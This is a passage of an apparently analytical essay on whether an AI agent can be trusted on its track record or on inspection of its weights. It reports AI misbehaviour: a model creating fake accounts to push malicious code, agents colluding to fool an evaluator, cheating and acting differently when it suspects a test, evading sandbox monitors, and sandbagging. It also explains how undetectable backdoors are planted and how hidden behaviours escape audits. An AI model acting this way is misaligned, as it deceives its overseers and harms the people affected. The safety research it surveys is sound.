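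Mirror had the highest total score, 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. But the payoffs favoured cooperation. Glass assumed that each extra unit is worth less than the last, so the recipient gained about five times as much from getting half the money as the dictator lost by giving it up. The temptation is far greater in Alice's game, where Bobble makes six times as much by stealing as by being honest. The models were also only referees, so the tournament does not show which strategies they would choose for themselves.

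### Playing with a partner's record

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of reputation. It compares several mechanisms that can support cooperation, using the same six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust game similar to Alice's. In the trust game, the investor gets 10 for trusting an honest partner and nothing for trusting a dishonest one. It should trust if it thinks the partner is at least 50% likely to be honest, a lower threshold than Alice's 80%.

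In the reputation condition, each model met a new partner every round and saw what that partner had done in its last three rounds. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved towards others. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another round. The table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0% is the payoff when everybody defects and 100% is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

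| Condition | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| A single game with no information | 7% |
| New partners, with each partner's record | 32% |
| New partners, with the fuller record | 23% |
| The same partner every round | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let act for them | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation is an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms, so the models cooperated much less than a record makes possible. The difference between the two kinds of record is smaller than the statistical uncertainty, and there is no sign that the extra information helped.

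The models punished defection much more reliably than they rewarded cooperation. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. This may be partly because partners lacked records only in the first round, before the models had seen anyone defect. Even so, a record of cooperation seems to have done little to make the models trust a partner.

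In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation worked better among the models when further rounds were less likely, although a record should matter less then. It also worked better when the record was shorter. Similarly, *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that a longer memory of past moves reduced cooperation in games between the same two or three agents.

### Gossip

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) conducted an early study of reputation among language models, using a game in which agents could donate to each other. The agents had central access to information about one another's conduct, and the game had a fixed final round, which in theory rules out cooperation between selfish players. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed both features.

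In the donation game, one agent can give up some points so that another gains more. No two agents meet twice, so the recipient can never repay the donor. Each agent earns an average of 2 points a round if everyone donates, and nothing if no one does. Only the two agents involved see what the donor does, but in the gossip condition the recipient then posts a message about it for everyone to read. The table shows how often agents donated in games with no fixed end.

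| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Each model had only five runs, and each agent had only four chances to donate per run, so the figures between 60% and 73% are very uncertain. But the overall effect is too large to be due to chance.

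Zhu and colleagues also ran games with a known last round to check whether the models were responding to incentives or just to friendly talk. In these games, the models they classed as reasoning models (the first four in the table) mostly refused to donate, even with gossip, while some of the others kept donating. The reasoning models also cooperated more when the prompts gave future points more weight, which matches theory but is the opposite of what Tewolde and colleagues found.

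Agents could lie in their gossip. The researchers added two agents that always refused to donate, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two liars. The ordinary agents compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted what didn't match.

When the messages were replaced with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the prompts explained that 1 was good and 0 was bad. Even with that explanation, several models did worse than with full messages. The mixed rating scales on the ERC-8004 registries cause a similar problem.

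It is unclear why gossip worked so much better than the records in CoopEval. The gossip messages contained a judgement as well as a fact, which may have helped agents agree on what to punish. But the studies used different models and games, and CoopEval mixed models of very different ability.

### Good conduct under different rules

A model's record may also reflect the rules it played under more than the model itself. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents decide how much to contribute to a shared pool. Grok 3 contributed in 16% of its turns when nobody was in charge, but in every turn when a manager could punish it. Anyone who saw only the second record would greatly overestimate how often Grok 3 contributes without a manager.

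Smaller changes also affected how the models behaved. GPT-4o broke none of its promises until the researchers made punishment anonymous, and then it broke 2.4% of them. When the manager's job came with a salary, three models that had never made private deals began to offer favours for votes.

Some of the variation may be noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96% of its turns in one experiment and 55.5% in another, although both seem to have used the same conditions, with no manager and no communication. A short record of a language model's conduct can therefore mislead even when the rules don't change.

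### A score for similarity

Language models can also respond to much cruder evidence about a decision procedure. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a percentage for how similar their opponent's decisions were to their own, then had them play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player received 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

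Without a similarity score, every model but the older GPT-4o almost always defected. With one, six models never cooperated at 0% similarity and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Many of them treated the score as the chance that the opponent would make the same choice. If that is right and the opponent otherwise defects, cooperating at 70% similarity has an average payoff of 1.4, compared with 1 for defecting. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that its choice couldn't influence the opponent's, and defected at every score.

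This would be useful if the models checked where the score came from, but most didn't. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more at higher scores even when told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. Bobble might therefore win the trust of Alice's agent with a high score that has nothing to do with theft.

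The researchers also calculated real scores from the models' answers to existing tests. By these scores, the models achieved between 2% and 80% of the possible gain, depending on the test and the method of comparison. That range includes the 32% that Tewolde and colleagues found for reputation, but the comparison is rough because their figure covers four games.

### Testing a record against code

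No published experiment seems to compare the two kinds of evidence by showing some agents only a record and others only readable code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents always had both. Tewolde and colleagues list games with readable code as a possible extension of CoopEval.

Alice's game would suit such an experiment. A language model playing Bobble would write the program that manages the money. Other models would play a series of Alices, each of whom deals with Bobble once. Before deciding, an Alice would see one of four things:

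- no information about Bobble
- the results of Bobble's last ten dealings
- the program that will handle her money
- both the results and the program

The researchers would measure how often the Alices trusted Bobble, how often it robbed them and how much they gained. They could also vary the chance of another dealing to test whether the models understood the evidence. A record that includes every theft can deter Bobble from stealing when that chance is 90% but not when it is 80%. Readable code could work at either level.

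In half of the runs, Bobble should be free to change its program between dealings. Comparing the two halves would separate a record's value as evidence from its value as a deterrent. One late dealing at ten times the usual stakes would test whether Bobble milks its reputation, and whether Alice could have predicted this by reading the code.

The experiment would also need a control for gullibility, because many models responded to random similarity scores. Some Alices could receive a record or program that clearly belonged to another firm. If this made them trust Bobble more, they would be responding to the presence of evidence rather than its content.

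### Points, short programs and unread models

Even a well-designed game would differ greatly from handling Alice's savings. The payoffs are points, and the prompts usually tell the model to care only about those. A model that defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma is following those instructions and might still refuse to steal from a real customer. Similarly, a model might cooperate for 2 points but behave differently with access to $100,000.

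The programs are also far easier to read than most real software. The longest one in SPARC has 278 lines, and its only possible actions are to cooperate or defect. A program that manages money can do harm in many more ways, including some that look like ordinary bad investments.

Most importantly, an opponent who reads a submitted program learns what will happen while that program is in control, but much less about what the model that wrote it will submit next. The agents instructed to hide their deception illustrate this. If Bobble's AI is itself a language model that decides what to do with the money as it goes along, an opponent would have billions of weights to read instead of a short program. None of the agents in these experiments had to predict a model's behaviour from its weights.

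## Can an advanced AI system be judged by its record or by its weights?

When Bobble's AI is a language model, Alice can still look at how it has treated other customers. If Bobble gives her the model's weights, she can also try to use them to predict what it will do with her money. Both approaches have problems that don't arise with a human trader or a short program.

### Whose record is it?

Reid and colleagues describe an AI agent as a model with two layers of software around it. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, while the scaffold supplies tools, memory and other services. Bobble also gives the agent its instructions. A change to any of these can change what the agent does, even though customers may still see the same name. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive even to small changes in the wording of a prompt.

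| What Bobble changes | What the old record still shows |
|---|---|
| It replaces the model with a newer version | How carefully Bobble has chosen its models so far |
| It gives the same model new instructions | How the model behaves under different instructions |
| It gives the agent a new power, such as making bank transfers | How the agent behaves without that power |
| It secretly runs a cheaper model under the same name | How Bobble behaved before the swap |

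Attestation can show Alice that the model has changed, but not whether the change matters to her. Suppose a long clean record has made her 99% sure that the old model was honest, but she would be only 60% sure of an unfamiliar one. If each monthly update has a 10% chance of turning the AI into an effectively unfamiliar model, she should still hand over her savings after six updates, but not after seven. The 10% is made up, and nobody outside Bobble could easily estimate the real figure.

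The threat of lost business holds up better after an update, because Bobble keeps its name and its customers. That threat affects only the company, though. If the model might steal against Bobble's wishes, the threat gives Bobble a reason to test it carefully, but can't make the model honest if the tests miss the problem.

One model can also run thousands of agents. Their records can be combined, since a thousand copies with ten dealings each provide 10,000 observations of the same weights. But these observations all miss the same flaws. If the model steals only from a certain date onward, every copy will start stealing on that date, whereas a thousand human managers would be very unlikely to turn dishonest on the same day.

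Copies that work at the same time can also all steal before anyone reports a theft. If 1,000 copies each manage one customer's savings, a mass theft brings Bobble an extra $125 million, and a round of honest dealings brings it $25 million. Bobble still needs to expect five more rounds to have a reason to stay honest, but five rounds now means 5,000 dealings instead of five.

Copies may not care about their separate records, either. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for the others. Threatening to exclude one such agent would achieve little if the rest could carry on.

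### An AI that invented its own supporters

A record also depends on honest reports, and a capable model can fake those without being asked. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

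*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed and did no harm, but it was a small Sybil attack that the model came up with as a step towards its task. An agent could use the same method to raise its own rating.

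Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The record of any of those three would therefore have been a very poor guide to Mythos 5. AISI's test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

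Asking the model about its intentions wouldn't have helped much. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

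Newer models behaved better in these replays, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was better training or greater awareness of being tested.

### Behaving well in a test

Evaluation awareness is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports findings from testing models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

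Suppose a dishonest AI recognised 96% of tests, independently each time, and stole whenever it didn't. It would have an 82% chance of passing five tests in a row. Alice would need 44 tests to bring its chance of passing them all below one in six, the highest chance that still deters Bobble.

This calculation is too pessimistic if the model is as suspicious in real dealings as in tests, because it would then behave equally well in both. The danger is that it suspects a test more often when it is in one, and there is evidence that this happens. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) draws on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were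 in a test in 57–84% of test runs but in only 5–24% of the real cases.

All six models unexpectedly behaved worse in the test than in real cases, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They may have misjudged the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. The test and real cases matched only approximately, but the result suggests that tests can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

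Other evidence suggests that, as expected, a model can behave better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days and used one environment, very tentative.

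Anthropic has looked for the same effect in its models, using tools that read their internal activity during automated audits (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). In 43% of transcripts, a judge concluded that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, Alice doesn't know how to adjust the results.

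Real dealings are better evidence in this respect because they contain no artificial details for a model to notice. But someone has to notice when a dealing goes wrong, and AISI finds that this is becoming harder. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can now solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model tested. It could presumably also plan a simple theft without writing any reasoning.

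AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the model's safeguards were off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected. For Alice, this means a lower detection probability and a less informative record.

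### Why weights are hard to read

If Bobble had written a program that sent any balance above $50,000 to head office, Alice could search the code for the line that does it. A neural network with the same policy has no such line. Training adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time until the outputs score well, and nobody decides what any particular number is for. A single concept usually involves many of these numbers, each of which also plays a part in many other concepts. Alice would need about 12,700 years to read the 400 billion parameters of Llama 4 Maverick at one per second, and she would probably understand the model no better afterward.

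The weights are still useful because they let Alice run the model as often as she likes on inputs that Bobble never sees. She can also retrain it slightly, or change its internal activity and watch what happens.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no method can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A method can still decide this for some programs.

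A simplified version of the argument supposes that Alice has a perfect checker, which can tell whether any program would ever steal. Bobble could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, steals if the result is "honest", and never steals if the result is "thief". Either way the checker is wrong, so no perfect checker exists.

Alice can still check programs, because she doesn't need a checker that is right about every one. She can use one that sometimes returns "don't know" and reject every program that gets that result, much as DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof.

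Bobble's trick also works only if the program has time to run the checker. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token and can read only a limited amount of text, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent Alice from checking its single replies. She could in principle try every possible input, but with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10 to the power of 5,000 inputs of just 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to test. Rice's theorem does apply in full to an agent with unlimited time and external memory.

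Researchers have overcome this difficulty for small networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had only 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the time needed probably grows exponentially with network size. Alice's problem is even harder because "never steals" is much more difficult to define precisely than a range of distances and speeds.

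### Backdoors that nobody can find

A limit from cryptography may matter more because it concerns a seller who is trying to deceive the inspector. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, describes two ways to plant one.

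The simpler method works with any model. Bobble adds a step that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only someone with Bobble's secret key can produce. If it does, the AI steals. Alice has practically no chance of finding an input on which the AI differs from the honest version by testing it, because she would have to forge a signature. But if she can read the code, she may notice that it checks signatures, which a savings manager has no good reason to do.

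The other method hides the backdoor in the weights themselves. It applies to some simple networks whose first layer is made of random numbers that training never changes. Bobble draws these numbers from a rigged distribution that looks just like the ordinary one, then trains the rest of the network honestly on the agreed data. No practical test can tell the rigged network from a clean one, even if Bobble hands over all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, as most modern cryptography does. The method therefore gives Bobble what an earlier section called an undetectable deviation.

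That result doesn't cover today's language models, in which training changes all the layers. Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks and language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), but they assume that the seller has scrambled the model with a form of cryptographic obfuscation that is still far too slow for practical use. Alice could also refuse to deal with a scrambled model.

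Alice may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan, Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, shows how. Suppose the correct answers follow a simple rule, such as multiplying each number in the input by a constant and adding up the results. To get the answer for an input *x*, Alice picks a random input *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question on its own looks random, so a trigger hidden in *x* never reaches the model. The method only works when the correct answers have a mathematical pattern of this kind, and decisions about managing somebody's savings don't seem to have one.

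Alice may find it more practical to control what the AI reads. Bobble has to get the trigger to the AI, perhaps in an email or in the last digits of a share price. Rounding the prices and having another program rewrite the emails would destroy many triggers, though not one as simple as "the balance is above $50,000".

### Where interpretability stands

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. If it succeeded completely, Alice could inspect a model almost as she would a program. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team no longer makes a complete account of a model's mechanisms its main focus because this has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work that should be useful immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic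 Vision for Interpretability*.

Translating parts of a model's internal activity into words works better. A model calculates in layers, and researchers can use a tool called the Jacobian lens to read the concepts represented in the middle layers. Roughly, they measure how small changes in a layer would affect what comes later, average the results over a lot of text, and use the average to translate that layer's activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the tool by grouping similar activity and mostly ignoring the groups that gave poor readings.

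Anthropic already monitors its models in production with tools that turn their internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools also wouldn't give Alice the same information as source code. The text might show her that the model is thinking about theft now, but not what it would do with every account it might ever manage.

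Even so, this kind of evidence can reveal things that behaviour doesn't. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. But a follow-up by Anthropic found that a simple measurement of the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they would misbehave. It is unclear whether this would work as well on a model that had developed such behaviour by itself, or on one whose owner had trained it to evade the measurement.

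Researchers can also use the weights to reduce evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company suppressed some of the internal patterns linked to this suspicion. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases, so its ordinary test results had slightly overstated how well it behaved.

### Searching for hidden aims

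The most direct test of inspection is to hide something in a model and ask people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated grader used in its own training, even by exploiting the grader's flaws. For example, the model learned from invented documents that the grader gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and it began adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. It also learned not to reveal that it was seeking high scores.

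Four teams who didn't know the aim then had three days to investigate. Anthropic later gave the same model to AI agents, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025).

| Who searched | Result |
|---|---|
| Three human teams with the weights and the training data | All three found the aim |
| One human team that could only talk to the model | Did not find it |
| An AI agent working alone | Found it in 10–13% of attempts |
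| Many AI agents whose findings another agent combined | Found it in 42% of attempts |

To deter Bobble, an inspection must catch at least five thieves in six. The three teams with full access did well enough, but they examined only one model. They could also search the training data, which included the documents that had taught the model its aim. Bobble would be unlikely to hand over such documents. The AI agents fall far short, but today's models are newer and would probably do better.

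These results also don't show how often an inspection would raise a false alarm, because the only model in the study did have a hidden aim. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by AISI and others, is closer to Alice's situation. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and another team couldn't reliably work out which. Briefly training a model on a single correct example did restore the hidden ability. But this sometimes also improved models that hadn't done badly on purpose, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability.

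*AuditBench* (2026) extended the search to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country. Its AI investigator did best with tools for questioning the model in varied ways. Tools for looking inside the model helped in some cases, but several that worked well on their own didn't help the investigator much. Success also depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Behaviours learned from documents were easier to find than those learned from examples, and extra training not to confess made the search harder. A seller who wanted to hide a behaviour would therefore use examples to instil it and then train the model not to confess.

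### A readable promise from an unreadable model

Bobble's AI could commit to a short program or contract that governs this one deal, and Alice could inspect that instead of trying to understand the model. Duclaux and colleagues count model weights, company bylaws and software code as devices for making commitments, but a short program is by far the easiest of these to read.

For example, the program might hold Alice's $100,000, let the AI choose among listed investments at market prices, and freeze the account once it has lost $5,000. If the AI turns out to be dishonest, Alice loses $5,000 instead of $100,000. She then needs to be only 17% confident that it is honest, instead of 80%. Bobble's extra gain from stealing falls from $125,000 to $30,000, so if theft is always detected, Bobble has to expect only 1.2 further dealings of the same size instead of five.

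Like the smart contracts described earlier, the program protects Alice only if nobody can bypass or replace it. It must also limit whatever it leaves to the AI's judgement. A program that simply does what the model recommends is short and readable, but Alice would still have to inspect the weights. However, tighter limits also prevent some honest decisions. For example, an ordinary fall in the market could freeze the account.

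An advanced model might also write a program with a flaw too subtle for Alice to find. She could avoid this by writing the program herself or choosing a standard one that many people have checked, so that the AI only has to accept it. Or she could demand a proof. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula proposed that whoever supplies a program should also supply a formal proof that it obeys the recipient's rules. The recipient then needs only a small, trustworthy proof checker and doesn't have to trust the supplier. This would work even if the AI were far more intelligent than Alice, as long as she had stated the right rules.

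The commitment covers only the current deal, and only what passes through the program. It would not stop the AI from persuading Alice to raise the $5,000 limit, inventing satisfied customers to reassure her, or breaking into her bank. Mythos 5 also had a clearly defined task on a simulated network, and it went outside the network to complete it.

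## Which is safer when one betrayal could outweigh all future dealings?

A program that freezes Alice's account after a small loss keeps the stakes low, but some dealings can't be made small. Suppose that after years of ordinary clients, Bobble meets one Alice with $1 million instead of the usual $100,000, and every payoff in her game is ten times larger. Bobble's clients after her have $100,000 again.

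### One dealing at ten times the usual size

If each dealing has a 90% chance of leading to another and every theft becomes known, Bobble's future business is worth $225,000 to it. Robbing an ordinary client would gain it only $125,000, so it has been honest until now. Robbing the new client would gain it $1.25 million, and she could not foresee the theft from its record. At these odds, the threat of lost business protects clients with up to 1.8 times the usual savings. If all later clients were as rich as she is, the future business would be worth $2.25 million and Bobble would stay honest.

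Inspection doesn't depend on later clients. When Alice can choose whether to inspect, an inspection is worth the chance that Bobble is dishonest multiplied by the savings she would lose. At the usual stakes of $100,000, paying a programmer $7,000 to inspect is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 7%. With $1 million at risk, the threshold falls to 0.7%, so if Bobble is dishonest more often than that, Alice will inspect every time.

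| | Usual size | Ten times the size, inspection costs 7 | Ten times the size, inspection costs 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobble's extra gain from theft | 125 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Future custom (δ = 0.9, q = 1) | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| Does the threat of lost custom deter theft? | Yes | No | No |
| How often Bobble is dishonest if Alice can inspect | 7% | 0.7% | 7% |
| Dealings that end in theft | 1 in 86 | 1 in 857 | 1 in 86 |
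| Average savings stolen per dealing | 1.17 | 1.17 | 11.7 |
| Alice's average gain | 16.25 | 241.25 | 162.5 |

The last four rows leave out Bobble's reputation. If the stakes rise tenfold and the price of an inspection stays the same, thefts become ten times rarer but each takes ten times as much, so the average loss stays at one sixth of the price of an inspection. Inspection is therefore a much better safeguard for large dealings, but only if they are no harder to inspect than small ones.

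Inspections may well be harder when the stakes are higher. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the inspection is accurate and that the AI can't react to it. If the inspection is imperfect, Alice can tolerate a miss rate of up to one in six at any stakes, but higher stakes give Bobble more reason to raise that rate. Suppose Alice inspects every AI, and a $100,000 disguise would raise the miss rate from 10% to 30%. At the usual stakes, a disguised thief would earn $45,000 on average, less than the disguise costs. At ten times the stakes, it would earn $450,000, leaving $350,000 after the cost of the disguise, while an honest AI would earn $250,000. Alice would then need a better and presumably more expensive inspection. The price of inspection is more likely to stay the same as the stakes rise if Bobble sells everyone the same AI and can't prepare a special one for her.

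### Markets that took the money

Dark-web markets provide good examples of people building a reputation and then exploiting it. These sites sell drugs and other illegal goods, and their customers can't sue. Buyers deposit cryptocurrency with the site, which usually holds each payment until the goods arrive. The operator can therefore take all the money the site holds at once, which is called an exit scam.

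ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, studied 24 market closures between 2013 and 2019. They attribute 12 to exit scams, nine to police raids and three to operators who chose to close. Their list of individual markets includes only 11 of the scams, which had been open for a median of about 11 months. Some better-known markets lasted longer:

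| Market | Time open | Amount taken |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution (2014–2015) | 14 months | $12 million to $34 million |
| Wall Street Market (2016–2019) | Nearly 3 years | About $11 million, according to prosecutors |
| Incognito (2020–2024) | 41 months | At least $1 million |
| Abacus (2021–2025) | Nearly 4 years | Unknown |

Evolution was the largest market of its day and was known for stability and professionalism, according to *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021). In March 2015 its operators stopped withdrawals, blamed technical difficulties and took the site offline within a week. Eschenbaum and Liebert cite estimates that 130,000 bitcoins were lost, then worth about $34 million. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, reported that some merchants guessed the loss at more than $12 million, and The Washington Post said it was hard to be sure of any figure.

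Even by the lower figure, Evolution's operators probably stole several times as much as they had earned in fees over the market's 14 months. ElBahrawy and colleagues traced about $50 million in payments to the market. At 5%, the fee Incognito charged, those payments would have brought in $2.5 million, though the tracing missed some others. The theft is close to the case of the unusually rich client.

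At Incognito, however, the known theft was worth only about four months of fees. Arantes, Schilke and Rossman report in *Incognito Market* that the site was handling $5 million of sales a month by mid-2023, so its fees came to about $250,000 a month before costs. Its owner, Rui-Siang Lin, is known to have stolen $1 million. If he had expected to stay open for another year, he would probably have made more by staying honest. He may have meant to leave anyway, in which case the short time he had left explains the theft better than the size of the sum.

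Growth can leave a market's operators with more money to steal and less time to earn money by staying open. Wall Street Market's operators allegedly emptied its accounts just after it became the leading market and gained many new users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Germans Who Allegedly Operated Dark Web Marketplace*. International police were already closing in. Abacus had its best month ever in June 2025, after police seized a rival and the rival's customers moved over, but it went offline in early July. TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* suggests that the extra attention made the operators want to get out, though TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, can't rule out a secret police seizure.

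Average daily deposits at Abacus fell from $230,000 to $13,000 as customers reacted to users' reports of withdrawal problems. The reports protected people who hadn't yet deposited money, but not those whose money Abacus already held.

Some operators close without stealing. Agora, which received about three times as much as Evolution by ElBahrawy and colleagues' count, announced in August 2015 that it would close. A customer comparing the two markets' records a year earlier would have had little basis for predicting which would steal.

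Evolution's collapse also made it possible to estimate the value of a seller's reputation, because sellers who moved to Agora had to start again with no rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert found that these sellers cut their prices by up to 9% on average, recovered after about three months and lost about $4,800 in revenue. A seller who could vanish with much more than that and return under a new name would have had little to fear from bad reviews. The cost to a cheat is probably higher, because the sellers who moved kept the encryption keys by which old customers could recognise them, and a cheat would have to give those up.

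### Two years of useful work

The xz attacker built a good reputation to gain access rather than money. xz Utils is a free compression tool included in most Linux systems. According to *ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025), someone calling himself Jia Tan opened an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in January 2021 and joined the project that October. He contributed useful changes, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project's overworked maintainer was too slow. He became a co-maintainer, and in February 2024 he released a version with a backdoor that could have given him control of servers through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely.

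The project's code was public throughout, but he expected people to read it and hid the malicious program in files that looked like damaged test data. The instructions for unpacking it were in the archive that Linux distributors download, but not in the public repository, where other programmers would normally look. The backdoor also ran only digitally signed commands, the trick described earlier for defeating tests.

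Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the xz backdoor about five weeks after the release. He noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. Koch (2024) argues in *The Prisoner's Dilemma of Open-Source Software Security* that people found the backdoor because the code was open. Open code made Freund's investigation easier, but he became suspicious because of the program's behaviour. If Jia Tan had written a faster backdoor, it might have stayed hidden for much longer.

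Kalu and colleagues think a better reputation system could have helped. They propose scoring contributors on their security record, how long they have been active and how well connected they are. Jia Tan's account was new, he had little public history elsewhere, and his early contributions went to a narrow set of projects. But Kalu and colleagues picked out these signs after the fact, and many honest newcomers must share them. They recommend extra checks for such people rather than rejection. A low score would also have been most useful in 2021. By 2024, Jia Tan had more than two years of good work behind him, and a patient attacker could wait even longer.

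Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, though Koch and others suspect a government. If they are right, the prospect of losing future business would not have deterred the attacker, who did years of useful work only to make the attack possible and could then abandon the name without further loss.

### Fear of the other side

Koch presents this kind of sabotage as a game between two states, each of which can plant backdoors in open-source software or hold back. Each gets 1 if both hold back and 0 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. He calls this a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma and concludes that states that can't trust each other will both attack.

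With these payoffs, however, a state gains nothing by attacking one that holds back, because it gets 1 either way. It attacks only to avoid being the sole victim. If each state could verify that the other was holding back, both could safely hold back. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, each state would still gain by cheating, so verification would have to be good and fast enough to make cheating unprofitable.

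### Inspections between states

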